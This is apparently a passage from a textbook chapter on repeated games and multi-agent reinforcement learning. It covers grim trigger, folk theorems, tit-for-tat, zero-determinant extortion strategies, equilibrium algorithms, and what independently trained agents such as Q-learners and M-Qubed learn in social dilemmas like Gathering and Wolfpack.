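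The threat in grim trigger is credible in the prisoner's dilemma because once both players defect forever, neither gains by switching back alone. The same kind of threat can fail in other games. If two drivers in repeated chicken agree to yield, and each threatens to dare forever if the other ever dares, the threat isn't credible because yielding is still better than crashing into a driver who keeps daring. A credible alternative is to switch permanently to the equilibrium in which the offender yields and the other dares. Yielding now is then at least as good as daring if $6/(1-\delta) \ge 7 + 2\delta/(1-\delta)$, which holds when $\delta \ge 1/5$.

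### Why a known last round matters

If both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds, grim trigger no longer works. Both defect in round ten because there is no future to protect. Since nothing done in round nine can change that, both defect in round nine too, and so on back to round one. Each player gets 10 instead of 20. The same argument applies whenever the players know an upper limit on the number of rounds, even if the game will probably stop earlier. With a constant $\delta$, the players always expect the same number of further rounds, and there is no last round to reason back from. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues, who include repetition among the mechanisms they test on language models, use a biased coin flip after each round to decide whether the game continues.

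The argument assumes that each player is rational and expects the other to be, whatever has happened so far. Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Game Theoretic Analysis*, describe it as open to both empirical and theoretical criticism. It also depends on the one-shot game having only one equilibrium. Chicken has more than one, so the argument can fail even over two rounds. The drivers can plan to yield in round one and play the mixed equilibrium, worth 4.67 each, in round two. If exactly one driver dares in round one, that driver must instead yield in round two while the other dares. Following the plan is worth 6 + 4.67 = 10.67 to each driver, and daring in round one is worth 7 + 2 = 9. Both drivers can therefore yield in round one in equilibrium, even though they know when the game ends.

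### The folk theorems

Grim trigger supports one cooperative outcome, and other strategies support many more. The results that describe all these outcomes are called folk theorems, because game theorists knew the idea before anyone published it. The theorems rely on two definitions.

A payoff tuple is feasible if it is a weighted average of the tuples in the game's cells. Players can reach such an average by playing different joint actions in the right proportions. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it replies as well as it can:

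$$\underline{v}_i = \min_{x_{-i}} \max_{x_i} u_i(x_i, x_{-i})$$

A player's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff an opponent can hold it to when it best-responds, is 1 for each player in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in chicken. No equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less, because the player could do better by best-responding in every round.

Burkov and Chaib-draa state several folk theorems, including one for discounted payoffs in games where players observe each other's actions. Suppose a feasible payoff tuple $v$ gives every player more than its minmax value, and another feasible tuple gives every player less than $v$ does but still more than its minmax value. Then there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every discount factor $\delta$ between the threshold and 1, some subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players average payoffs of exactly $v$, where the average is the discounted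 sum multiplied by $1-\delta$. The second tuple lets the players punish an offender without going all the way down to its minmax value. Those who punish must also prefer punishing to being punished for failing to do so.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff pairs that qualify fill the region with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5), except for the edges where a player gets only 1. Mutual cooperation qualifies, and so does (2.4, 1.2), which the players get if Column always cooperates and Row defects in two rounds out of every five. Column accepts this if the alternative is permanent mutual defection, which gives each player 1. Permanent defection is itself an equilibrium for every $\delta$.

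Self-interest is therefore consistent with cooperation, exploitation and permanent defection, and does not by itself predict which will occur. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that subgame perfection places virtually no restriction on what players do over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game, so watching the players does little to narrow the prediction. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, exclude equilibria that depend on the exact value of the discount factor $\delta$ by requiring a single set of strategies to remain an equilibrium for all high enough values of $\delta$. They find that a form of the folk theorem still holds when players can observe each other's actions.

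These strategies can be simple. An agent playing grim trigger only has to remember whether anyone has defected. According to a 1988 result by Ehud Kalai and William Stanford, which Burkov and Chaib-draa describe, a machine with finitely many internal states can approximate any subgame perfect equilibrium of a discounted repeated game as closely as we like. This matters for artificial agents with limited memory. A later section describes training methods that can find reciprocal strategies from experience.

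### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. It became famous around 1980, when it won computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using it never outscores its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has defected. It won on total points because it reached mutual cooperation with many opponents and lost little to the rest.

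The ranking in the tournaments depended on which strategies took part, although many people took the results to show that tit-for-tat was the best strategy. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings.

With the running payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If Column uses tit-for-tat, Row loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 in the next round, if there is one. Cooperating is therefore a best reply to tit-for-tat when $2\delta \ge 1$. Above this threshold of 1/2, two players using tit-for-tat are in a Nash equilibrium.

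But that equilibrium is generally not subgame perfect. Suppose Row has just defected against a cooperating Column. Under tit-for-tat, Column defects while Row cooperates in the next round, then they swap, and so on forever. Column gets 3, 0, 3, 0, and so on, which is worth $3/(1-\delta^2)$. If Column ignored the defection and cooperated, both players would return to permanent cooperation, worth $2/(1-\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.9$, retaliating is worth 15.8 and forgiving is worth 20. Forgiving is better whenever $\delta$ exceeds 1/2, so players patient enough to be deterred by tit-for-tat would rather not carry out its threat, except at exactly 1/2, where they are indifferent. Burkov and Chaib-draa explain that checking a one-round deviation like this is enough because, with discounted payoffs, if any deviation is profitable after some history, a deviation in just one round is profitable too.

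The same chain of retaliation makes tit-for-tat vulnerable to noise. If each player's intended action occasionally comes out as its opposite, one mistaken defection starts the alternation, in which each player averages 1.5. A second mistake can restore cooperation or cause mutual defection, which lasts until another mistake. In the long run, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four cells and average 1.5 each, the same as if they had tossed coins, and rarer mistakes only make this take longer.

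Baumann notes that more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat can do better because they stop this escalation. If a player forgives each defection with probability $g$, cooperating with it raises the chance that it cooperates in return by only $1-g$. Cooperating with such a player is at least as good as defecting if $2\delta(1-g) \ge 1$. With $\delta = 0.9$, a player can forgive up to 44% of defections before the other gains by defecting. If 1% of actions go wrong and both players forgive a third of defections, they cooperate about 97% of the time and average 1.97 each.

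The win-stay, lose-shift strategy repeats its last action after a payoff of 2 or 3 and changes it after 0 or 1. Two players using it recover from a mistaken defection after one round of mutual defection. *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* lists it, along with grim trigger and tit-for-tat, as a strategy that can form a cooperative Nash equilibrium, but whether it does depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs of the running example, a player who always defects against it alternates between 3 and 1. That averages 2, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 3 comes first, so a player who discounts the future at all does better by defecting.

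### Enforcing a relation between the payoffs

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player using a strategy with a short memory can force the two players' long-run average payoffs to satisfy a linear equation it chooses, within limits, whatever the other player does. The equation need not make the payoffs equal, as they are in the long run when both players use tit-for-tat.

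Let Row's strategy consist of four probabilities of cooperating, $p_{cc}$, $p_{cd}$, $p_{dc}$ and $p_{dd}$, one for each outcome of the previous round, with Row's action written first. Let $f_{cc}$, $f_{cd}$, $f_{dc}$ and $f_{dd}$ be the shares of rounds that end in each outcome over a very long match. Press and Dyson use determinants, which is why these are called zero-determinant strategies, but we can get the same result by counting how often Row cooperates in two ways. Directly, it is $f_{cc} + f_{cd}$. It is also the average of Row's four probabilities, weighted by how often each applies. Subtracting one from the other gives

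$$f_{cc}(p_{cc} - 1) + f_{cd}(p_{cd} - 1) + f_{dc}\,p_{dc} + f_{dd}\,p_{dd} = 0$$

Column can influence the shares, but Row alone sets the four numbers that multiply them. Suppose that Row sets each number equal to $\alpha u_1 + \beta u_2 + \gamma$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the players' payoffs in that outcome. The left-hand side then becomes the same combination of the average payoffs $s_1$ and $s_2$:

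$$\alpha s_1 + \beta s_2 + \gamma = 0$$

All four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Column can't escape by remembering more rounds. Press and Dyson prove that against an opponent who remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory produces the same scores as some strategy that also remembers one round.

A player can use this to fix the other player's average payoff. Suppose Row cooperates with probability 3/4 after Column cooperates and 1/4 after Column defects. Cooperating then lowers Column's payoff by 1 in the current round and raises it by an average of $2 \times 1/2 = 1$ in the next, so Column averages 1.5 whatever it does. Row can fix Column's average at any value from 1 to 2 this way, but it can't fix its own.

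Row can also practise extortion by demanding that its gain over mutual defection be twice Column's, so that $s_1 - 1 = 2(s_2 - 1)$. To find Row's probability of cooperating after each outcome, we take Row's gain minus twice Column's, divide by 5 to keep the probabilities in range, and add 1 if Row has just cooperated.

| Previous round (Row, Column) | Row's gain over 1 | Column's gain over 1 | Row's gain minus twice Column's | Divided by 5 | Row cooperates with probability |
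|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1/5 | 4/5 |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | −1 | 2 | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 2 | −1 | 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result is a version of tit-for-tat that always defects after Column defects, but cooperates only four times out of five after Column cooperates. If Column always defects, each player averages 1. If Column cooperates at random half the time, Row averages 1.6 and Column 1.3. If Column always cooperates, Row averages 2.2 and Column 1.6. Column's best response is therefore to cooperate in every round, even though Row gains twice as much as Column does from any improvement. Row could demand a larger multiple, but Column's payoff from always cooperating would then fall towards 1, and Row's payoff can't exceed 2.5. With a multiple of 1, the same calculation gives ordinary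 tit-for-tat.

How well extortion works depends on the opponent. Press and Dyson simulated a player that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its score against a fixed extorter, which demanded five times the other player's gain. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In every run, the adjusting player ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extorter 3.94 and the adjusting player 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens.

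An opponent who realises that the extorter might change its strategy can refuse to comply. In the worked example, defecting throughout lowers Column's payoff by 0.6 per round and Row's by 1.2. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. Refusing makes sense only if the extorter will notice and relent. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) supports this with a laboratory experiment in which an extortionate program outscored a generous one when people knew they were playing against a computer and the game was long enough.

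Two extorters do badly against each other. If each tries to make its gain twice the other's, both equations can hold only when both gains are zero. With the strategy above, each act of cooperation has a four-in-five chance of being returned, so cooperation dies out and both players end up with 1. An extorter that meets tit-for-tat also ends up with 1, because tit-for-tat always returns cooperation but the extorter does not.

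This limits extortion in evolving populations, where strategies with higher average payoffs become more common. Suppose that a share $e$ of the players are extorters, the rest always cooperate, and players meet at random. Extorters average $2.2 - 1.2e$ and cooperators $2 - 0.4e$, so extorters spread only until they make up a quarter of the population. If the others use tit-for-tat instead, extorters average 1 against everyone and die out. Once extorters are gone, unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players, so they may become common by chance, and extorters can then return. *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* points to this kind of drift as the reason no equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable.

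Adami and Hintze (2012) add in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* that extorters could do better if they recognised one another and cooperated among themselves. They expect this advantage would be short-lived because opponents would evolve to defeat the recognition.

### Computing an equilibrium with threats

The folk theorems also suggest a way to compute an equilibrium. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned them into an efficient algorithm for two players who care about their long-run average payoffs. It has three steps:

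1. For each player, solve the zero-sum game in which the other player tries only to keep its payoff down. This gives the player's minmax value and the other's punishment strategy.
2. Look for a joint action, or two joint actions to visit in a fixed sequence, that gives both players more than their minmax values.
3. Tell the players to follow this plan, and to punish anyone who departs from it for long enough to cancel the gain before resuming the plan.

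In the prisoner's dilemma, the first step gives minmax values of 1 and defection as the punishment. Mutual cooperation beats those values for both players. One round of punishment cancels the gain from defecting, since a player who defects and is then punished gets 3 + 1, the same as the 2 + 2 from cooperating twice. Two rounds of punishment make defecting a net loss. The punishments are credible because a finite number of bad rounds doesn't change the punisher's average over an infinite game. When no plan beats the minmax values for both players, an ordinary Nash equilibrium gives each player at least its minmax value, according to slides on the work from AT&T Labs-Research, where Michael Littman and Peter Stone both worked.

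Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is probably hard, even with two players (see the previous section). Finding one for the repeated game is easier because the players' planned actions do not have to be best responses within each round. Threats of retaliation keep the players to the plan, and a linear program can find those threats.

Threats work only if the other player can connect them with its own behaviour. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) tested a simple threat-based strategy called Godfather, which amounts to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, against Q-learners. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Godfather averaged 2.95 per round against a learner that could remember its own previous action, close to the 3 for mutual cooperation, but only 1.38 against one that remembered nothing.

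*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012) extends the method to pairs of agents that play a whole Markov game repeatedly. The algorithm searches for the pair of payoffs that maximises the smaller of the two agents' gains over their minmax values. At each step, it treats the agents as a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, then adjusts the weights to favour whichever agent is gaining less. Each step at least halves the area left to search, so the algorithm takes few steps. The hardness results for stationary equilibria in Markov games don't apply, because these agents remember earlier rounds.

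Equilibria of repeated games are harder to compute efficiently when there are more than two players. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is as hard as finding one in a two-player one-shot game. One difficulty is that two players who randomise independently must work out how to limit the third player's payoff, and this problem is no longer a two-player zero-sum game. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) recover a polynomial-time algorithm by assuming that the players have limited computing power and that secure public-key encryption exists.

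Even with two players, agents with separate owners may aim for different equilibria, as in one-shot chicken. Suppose Row's owner chooses the plan worth (2.4, 1.2), in which Row defects in two of every five rounds, while Column's owner chooses mutual cooperation. Column then punishes Row for its planned defections, and Row treats the punishment as a violation and punishes Column. Both agents are using strategies from efficient equilibria, but they may spend much of the game defecting.

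## What agents learn when each is trained only on its own reward

In independent training, each agent learns to increase its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. People can design strategies that sustain cooperation, such as tit-for-tat, but independently trained agents have to find such strategies themselves, and they may not.

### Two gradient learners in the prisoner's dilemma

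With cooperation probabilities $p$ and $q$, Row's expected payoff is $V_1 = 1 - p + 2q$, and Row's training changes only $p$. Row's gradient $\partial V_1 / \partial p$ is always −1, even though Column's cooperation is worth 2 to Row. Row's training therefore lowers $p$ at every step, and Column's lowers $q$ for the same reason. Suppose both probabilities start at 0.9 and fall by 0.1 per step. In each step, each agent gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.2 from the other's, so both payoffs fall by 0.1. After nine steps, both agents always defect, and each agent's payoff has fallen from 1.9 to 1.

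Welfare in this game is $2 + p + q$. If both agents had followed the gradient of welfare instead, both probabilities would have risen to 1.

How fast this happens depends partly on how the policy stores its probabilities. With $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, the gradient for $\theta$ is $-p(1-p)$, which is tiny when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. With steps of size 1, an agent that starts by cooperating 99% of the time takes about 110 steps to fall to 50%, and about 110 more to fall to 1%. Anyone who stopped training after 50 steps would find both agents still cooperating 98% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that they had learned to cooperate.

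### A moving target

When several agents learn at once, each faces a non-stationary environment, where the results of its actions change as the others change. In chicken, daring gives Row a reward $1 - 3r$ higher than yielding does if Column dares with probability $r$. While $r$ is 0.2, Row learns that daring is better by 0.4. If Column's training then raises $r$ to 0.5, daring becomes worse by 0.5, and what Row learned earlier is misleading. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the best policy doesn't apply, because it assumes a stationary environment.

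In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better by 1, so a change in the other player's behavior never reverses the gradient. Such a change can still leave a Q-learner with outdated estimates, because it updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. Suppose that two Q-learners have been defecting, and their estimates for defection have fallen towards 1. Their estimates for cooperation date from a time when the other sometimes cooperated, and are still at 1.5. Both may now switch to cooperation, and if they switch at the same time, they get 2 each and their estimates for cooperation rise. Later, one of them tries defecting against a cooperator, gets 3, and cooperation starts to break down.

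*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) summarises earlier proofs about an averaged version of this process, for learners with no memory of previous rounds. Permanent defection is always a resting point, and no resting point has a higher estimate for cooperation than for defection. For some payoffs and rates of exploration, there is also a resting point where the two estimates are equal and the agents cooperate part of the time. Neither agent is deterring the other from defecting there, and the paper reports that people consider this partial cooperation an artefact of the missing memory.

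### Learning without regret

The broadest positive result about independent learners concerns regret. After $T$ rounds, a player's average regret is how much more it would have earned per round with the best single action, if the others had played exactly as they did:

$$\text{Regret}_i(T) = \max_{a_i'} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t) \right]$$

A learning rule has no regret if its average regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other agents do. One such rule, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for each action and plays actions in proportion to their weights. After every round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the payoff that action would have earned. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. If the weights start equal and the factor is $e^{0.1u}$ for a payoff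 of $u$, the chance of cooperating falls to 0.7% after 50 rounds.

If every player uses a no-regret rule, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. To see why, let $\sigma$ be the share of rounds in which the players chose each joint action. A player's average regret is the most they could gain, under $\sigma$, by committing to one fixed action in advance. No player can gain this way in a coarse correlated equilibrium, so $\sigma$ approaches the set of these equilibria as every player's average regret vanishes.

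The theorem rules out lasting cooperation between no-regret learners in the prisoner's dilemma, because the game's only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. This is partly because regret is calculated with the other players' actions held fixed, which ignores how they would have reacted. Suppose that Row always cooperates with Column, who plays tit-for-tat, and gets 2 per round. Against Column's recorded actions, Row would have gotten 3 per round by defecting, so its regret is 1 per round. Row can remove that regret only by defecting, but then Column defects too and Row gets 1 per round. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, say that most no-regret algorithms learn short-sighted strategies in many repeated games because they ignore their influence on other players.

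The theorem also doesn't describe how strategies change from one round to the next. The literature review in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis et al., 2022) lists systems in which the averages converge while the players' strategies diverge, cycle or behave chaotically.

### Why learning can miss a Nash equilibrium

Play can cycle in a game introduced by the economist James Jordan. Three players sit in a ring, and each chooses one of two actions. A player gets 1 if its action differs from the next player's and 0 if it matches. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses either action with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 1/2.

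Gradient learners spiral away from this equilibrium. Each player's gradient depends only on the next player's probability, and small displacements grow over time. If the players instead switch one at a time to whichever action is better, they pass through six joint actions and return to the first. At each of these, two players get 1 and the third, who switches next, gets 0. Average play over the cycle is a coarse correlated equilibrium, as the regret theorem would lead us to expect. Each player averages 2/3 over the cycle, more than at the Nash equilibrium, so failing to reach a Nash equilibrium doesn't always leave the players worse off.

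Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, used the same game to prove a much more general result, that no uncoupled learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have exactly one. They call a rule uncoupled if the way a player adjusts its strategy doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs, though it may depend on their strategies. Independent training is uncoupled because each agent receives only its own reward.

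In rough outline, the proof for Jordan's game starts by changing the third player's payoffs slightly, so that in the new equilibrium the first player picks one action 51% of the time while the others still choose evenly. A rule that always finds equilibria must keep the first player at 51% there. But the first player's own payoffs haven't changed, and an uncoupled rule can't respond to a change in another player's payoffs. So it must also keep the first player at 51% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%. The same argument applies to every player, so when the others are at equilibrium, no player corrects its own error. Hart and Mas-Colell show that an equilibrium with this property can't be stable.

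The theorem doesn't assume that players are rational, so it covers bad learning rules as well as good ones, but it does assume that players adjust smoothly and without randomness. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by the same two economists, shows that players can avoid the theorem's limits by experimenting at random and remembering a little of past play. If a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, remembering the last two rounds is enough for such players to be sure of finding one eventually. However, these procedures work by searching, so they are of little practical use when training is expensive.

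Milionis and colleagues dropped the requirement that rules be uncoupled, and found that even rules with access to everyone's payoffs can fail to reach equilibrium. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. Under any deterministic rule without memory, some starting points don't lead to that loop. A version of the result for approximate equilibria covers a range of similar games and allows players to gain up to about 0.09 by deviating, on payoffs between 0 and 1.

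In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that the result for exact equilibria depends on a demanding definition of convergence and on numerical coincidences in the payoffs, which almost all games lack. For games without such coincidences, a trivial rule works by picking an equilibrium and moving straight towards it, but this requires finding the equilibrium before taking the first step. They conjecture that no rule whose steps are all quick to compute can reach equilibrium in every game unless all PPAD problems are easy. They prove this for two families of rules, but the general conjecture is open. The known hardness of computing equilibria doesn't prove the general conjecture, because a rule could have steps that are quick to compute and still need exponentially many of them.

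### Where independent learning converges

These are worst cases, and many games are easier. Hart and Mas-Colell list several classes of games in which some uncoupled rules reach Nash equilibria, including two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games, and games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. Biggar and colleagues add two-player games in which one player has only two actions. Even in zero-sum games, many standard rules circle the equilibrium, while modified ones, such as the extra-gradient method, converge to it.

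A potential game has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. When each agent increases its own payoff, it therefore also increases the potential. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game with potential $-(p + q)$. Welfare is $2 + p + q$, so it is lowest where the potential is highest. Independent learning converges to that point, where neither agent cooperates, so convergence does not guarantee cooperation.

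The stag hunt and chicken are also potential games, and in both the starting point decides the outcome. In the stag hunt, Row's gradient for hunting stag is $3q - 2$, where $q$ is Column's probability of hunting stag. Two gradient learners end up hunting stag together only if their initial probabilities sum to more than 4/3. If those probabilities are drawn at random, this happens 22% of the time, and otherwise both learn to hunt hare. In chicken, the driver who starts out even slightly more likely to dare, perhaps by chance, ends up always daring and gets 7, while the other learns to yield and gets 2.

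Simple rules that work with whole actions instead of probabilities need some randomness to converge. Suppose that both drivers yield, and each then keeps switching to its best reply to the other's last action. They will both dare, then both yield, and repeat this forever. If each instead switches with probability 1/2, there is an even chance that only one switches, which puts the pair in equilibrium. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) describes a result by the economist Peyton Young that a rule of this kind succeeds in every weakly acyclic game, meaning one where, from any joint action, some series of best replies by one player at a time leads to an equilibrium in which no player randomises. The paper also proves that with three or more players and enough actions, no rule in its simple class succeeds in every game that has such an equilibrium.

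### Q-learners that remember the last round

Memory makes cooperation possible because it lets an agent learn that the other's behaviour depends on its own. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained Q-learners with various kinds of memory. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a fixed opponent that makes the environment stationary. Playing against another Q-learner was harder because the other learner kept changing and didn't start out with a policy that encourages cooperation. Agents did best when they saw a longer history, stored their estimates in a lookup table instead of a recurrent neural network, and explored for longer.

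Later work identified where such learners can settle. Meylahn (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, found exactly three absorbing states for Q-learners that remember one round of the prisoner's dilemma, meaning states that learning doesn't leave once it arrives. At some discount factors the learners can also cycle. Bertrand and colleagues give three stable policies for the case where both agents use the same one:

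| Previous round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Exactly one defected | defect | defect | defect |
| Both defected | defect | defect | cooperate |

Tit-for-tat is absent, because patient agents would rather forgive a defection than retaliate, and learning therefore moves away from it.

Bertrand and colleagues then proved that Q-learners can get from permanent defection to win-stay, lose-shift. To see how, raise the payoff for mutual cooperation in the running example from 2 to 2.5, and let the discount factor be 0.6. Permanent defection is then worth 2.5 in total and permanent cooperation 6.25. Suppose that after mutual defection, the agents' estimates are 4 for defecting again and 3 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, they are 5.5 for defecting and 5 for cooperating. With a small step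 size and no exploration, learning has three phases:

1. Both defect, and the estimate for defecting again falls from 4 towards its true value of 2.5. When it drops below 3, both try cooperating.
2. Both now cooperate after mutual defection and defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate. The estimate for defecting after cooperation falls from 5.5, and soon drops below 5.
3. Both cooperate after mutual cooperation as well. The estimate for doing so rises towards 6.25, and they never go back.

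This works because the initial estimates for cooperation are optimistic enough to make the agents try it, and because both agents choose their actions from the same table of estimates. They always switch together, so without exploration neither ever finds out what happens when it defects against a cooperator. The agents in effect compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, which independent learners with separate tables can't be relied on to do.

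A second theorem shows that agents exploring a little still learn to cooperate with high probability if the steps are small enough. In 100 runs for each setting, the agents cooperated more often with smaller steps and less exploration, and never when they explored 20% of the time. Small neural networks showed the same pattern, going from permanent defection to win-stay, lose-shift in around 6,000 iterations. For agents that don't share a table, the evidence so far is only experimental. Bertrand and colleagues report that in experiments from *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), agents move between several strategies but play win-stay, lose-shift most of the time.

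The stability of win-stay, lose-shift also depends on the payoffs. The discount factor must exceed the ratio of the gain from defecting against a cooperator to the gain from replacing mutual defection with mutual cooperation. In the modified game that ratio is $0.5/1.5$, or one third. With the original payoffs it is $1/1$, which no discount factor below 1 can exceed, so the theorem doesn't apply. Grim trigger remains a possible cooperative outcome, but it is fragile. If each agent takes the wrong action 1% of the time, a pair using grim trigger soon falls into defection and returns to cooperation only when both err at once. In the long run the pair cooperates in only 0.5% of rounds.

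Results like these also depend on the learning rate. Dolgopolov observes in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* that earlier convergence results assumed a high learning rate, so that a single experimental action could switch the agents from defection to cooperation or back. Applications such as the pricing algorithms in a later section often use low rates.

### A learner built to compromise

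M-Qubed, the algorithm that Crandall and Goodrich designed for repeated games, is also self-interested. It observes the other player's actions but never its payoffs. To see why this makes compromise difficult, suppose that Row knows only its own payoffs:

| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Row plays b | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Whatever Column does, Row earns 0.3 more from a than from b, so a gradient learner moves towards a. Crandall and Goodrich point out that Row's payoffs fit three different games. If Column's payoffs equal Row's, a is the right choice, and both players can get 1.0. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, a is still right, but Row gets only 0.3. The game could also be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a and c give Row 0.3 and Column 0.4, while b and d give Row 0.7 and Column 0.6. Row then needs to try b, see whether Column responds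 with d, and return to a if it doesn't.

M-Qubed combines three learning biases. The first is to play a best response based on its current estimates of each action's value. It learns these estimates with Sarsa, which resembles Q-learning but updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next. The estimates depend on recent joint actions, so M-Qubed can learn how its behaviour affects the other player's. The second, an optimistic bias, makes it take calculated risks in the hope of a higher payoff. The third, a cautious bias, moves it towards its maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff, when attempts at compromise fail.

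Crandall and Goodrich proved that M-Qubed's long-run average payoff is never below the payoff it can guarantee itself, whoever it plays. In the prisoner's dilemma, that guaranteed payoff is 1, which a player can secure by always defecting. Cooperation is harder to guarantee, and their evidence for it is experimental. When M-Qubed played against itself, its average payoffs approached the Nash bargaining solution in many two-player games. This solution is the pair of payoffs that maximises the product of the players' gains over a disagreement point, here their guaranteed payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is mutual cooperation. M-Qubed also did well in tournaments with 17 learning algorithms.

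According to the M-Qubed paper, ordinary Q-learning neither guarantees a limit on its losses nor cooperates with a copy of itself. Some earlier algorithms cooperated with copies of themselves in many games but couldn't limit their losses against other opponents. An algorithm called Manipulator met all of the paper's criteria, but it needed the other player's payoffs. M-Qubed's results suggest that an agent trained only on its own reward can learn to cooperate if it remembers enough, expects a high enough reward from cooperating, and has a safe fallback. However, the games were small, and M-Qubed was given its own payoff table before play began.

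### Gathering and Wolfpack

In larger environments, agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies this with pairs of independent Q-learners, each with its own small neural network, in two grid worlds. Each agent's policy depended only on what it could currently see of the area around it, so it couldn't retaliate for something that happened earlier.

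In Gathering, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and apples grow back after a set time. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no reward itself, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition. The researchers measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in play, after 40 million training steps. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less so when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. When training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

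In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is higher if both are there. Cooperation was measured by the average number of wolves present at a capture, and it rose with the bonus for joint captures and with the radius. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. In some cases they met first and then hunted together, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

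Leibo and colleagues compared these worlds with simple games by taking policies from settings that produced cooperation and from settings that produced defection, then playing them against each other. The average rewards form a payoff table in which each player either cooperates or defects. For Gathering, most of the tables that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken. The paper's definition of a social dilemma is looser than the strict one and includes all three. One weakness of the method is that the "cooperators" in Gathering were trained where apples were plentiful, so they may never have learned to fight, rather than having learned to hold back.

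The researchers also varied the agents themselves:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more aggression | more lone hunting |
| Larger store of past experience | less aggression | less lone hunting |
| Larger neural network | more aggression | less lone hunting |

In Gathering, a higher discount factor makes agents more patient, so it becomes worthwhile for them to spend time removing a rival so that they can collect more apples later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 50 steps away is worth 0.61 of an immediate one, but with 0.9 it is worth only 0.005. When apples were so plentiful that one agent couldn't collect them all, even patient agents didn't learn to fight. The theory of repeated games might suggest the opposite effect, since in those games patience supports cooperation by making players fear retaliation.

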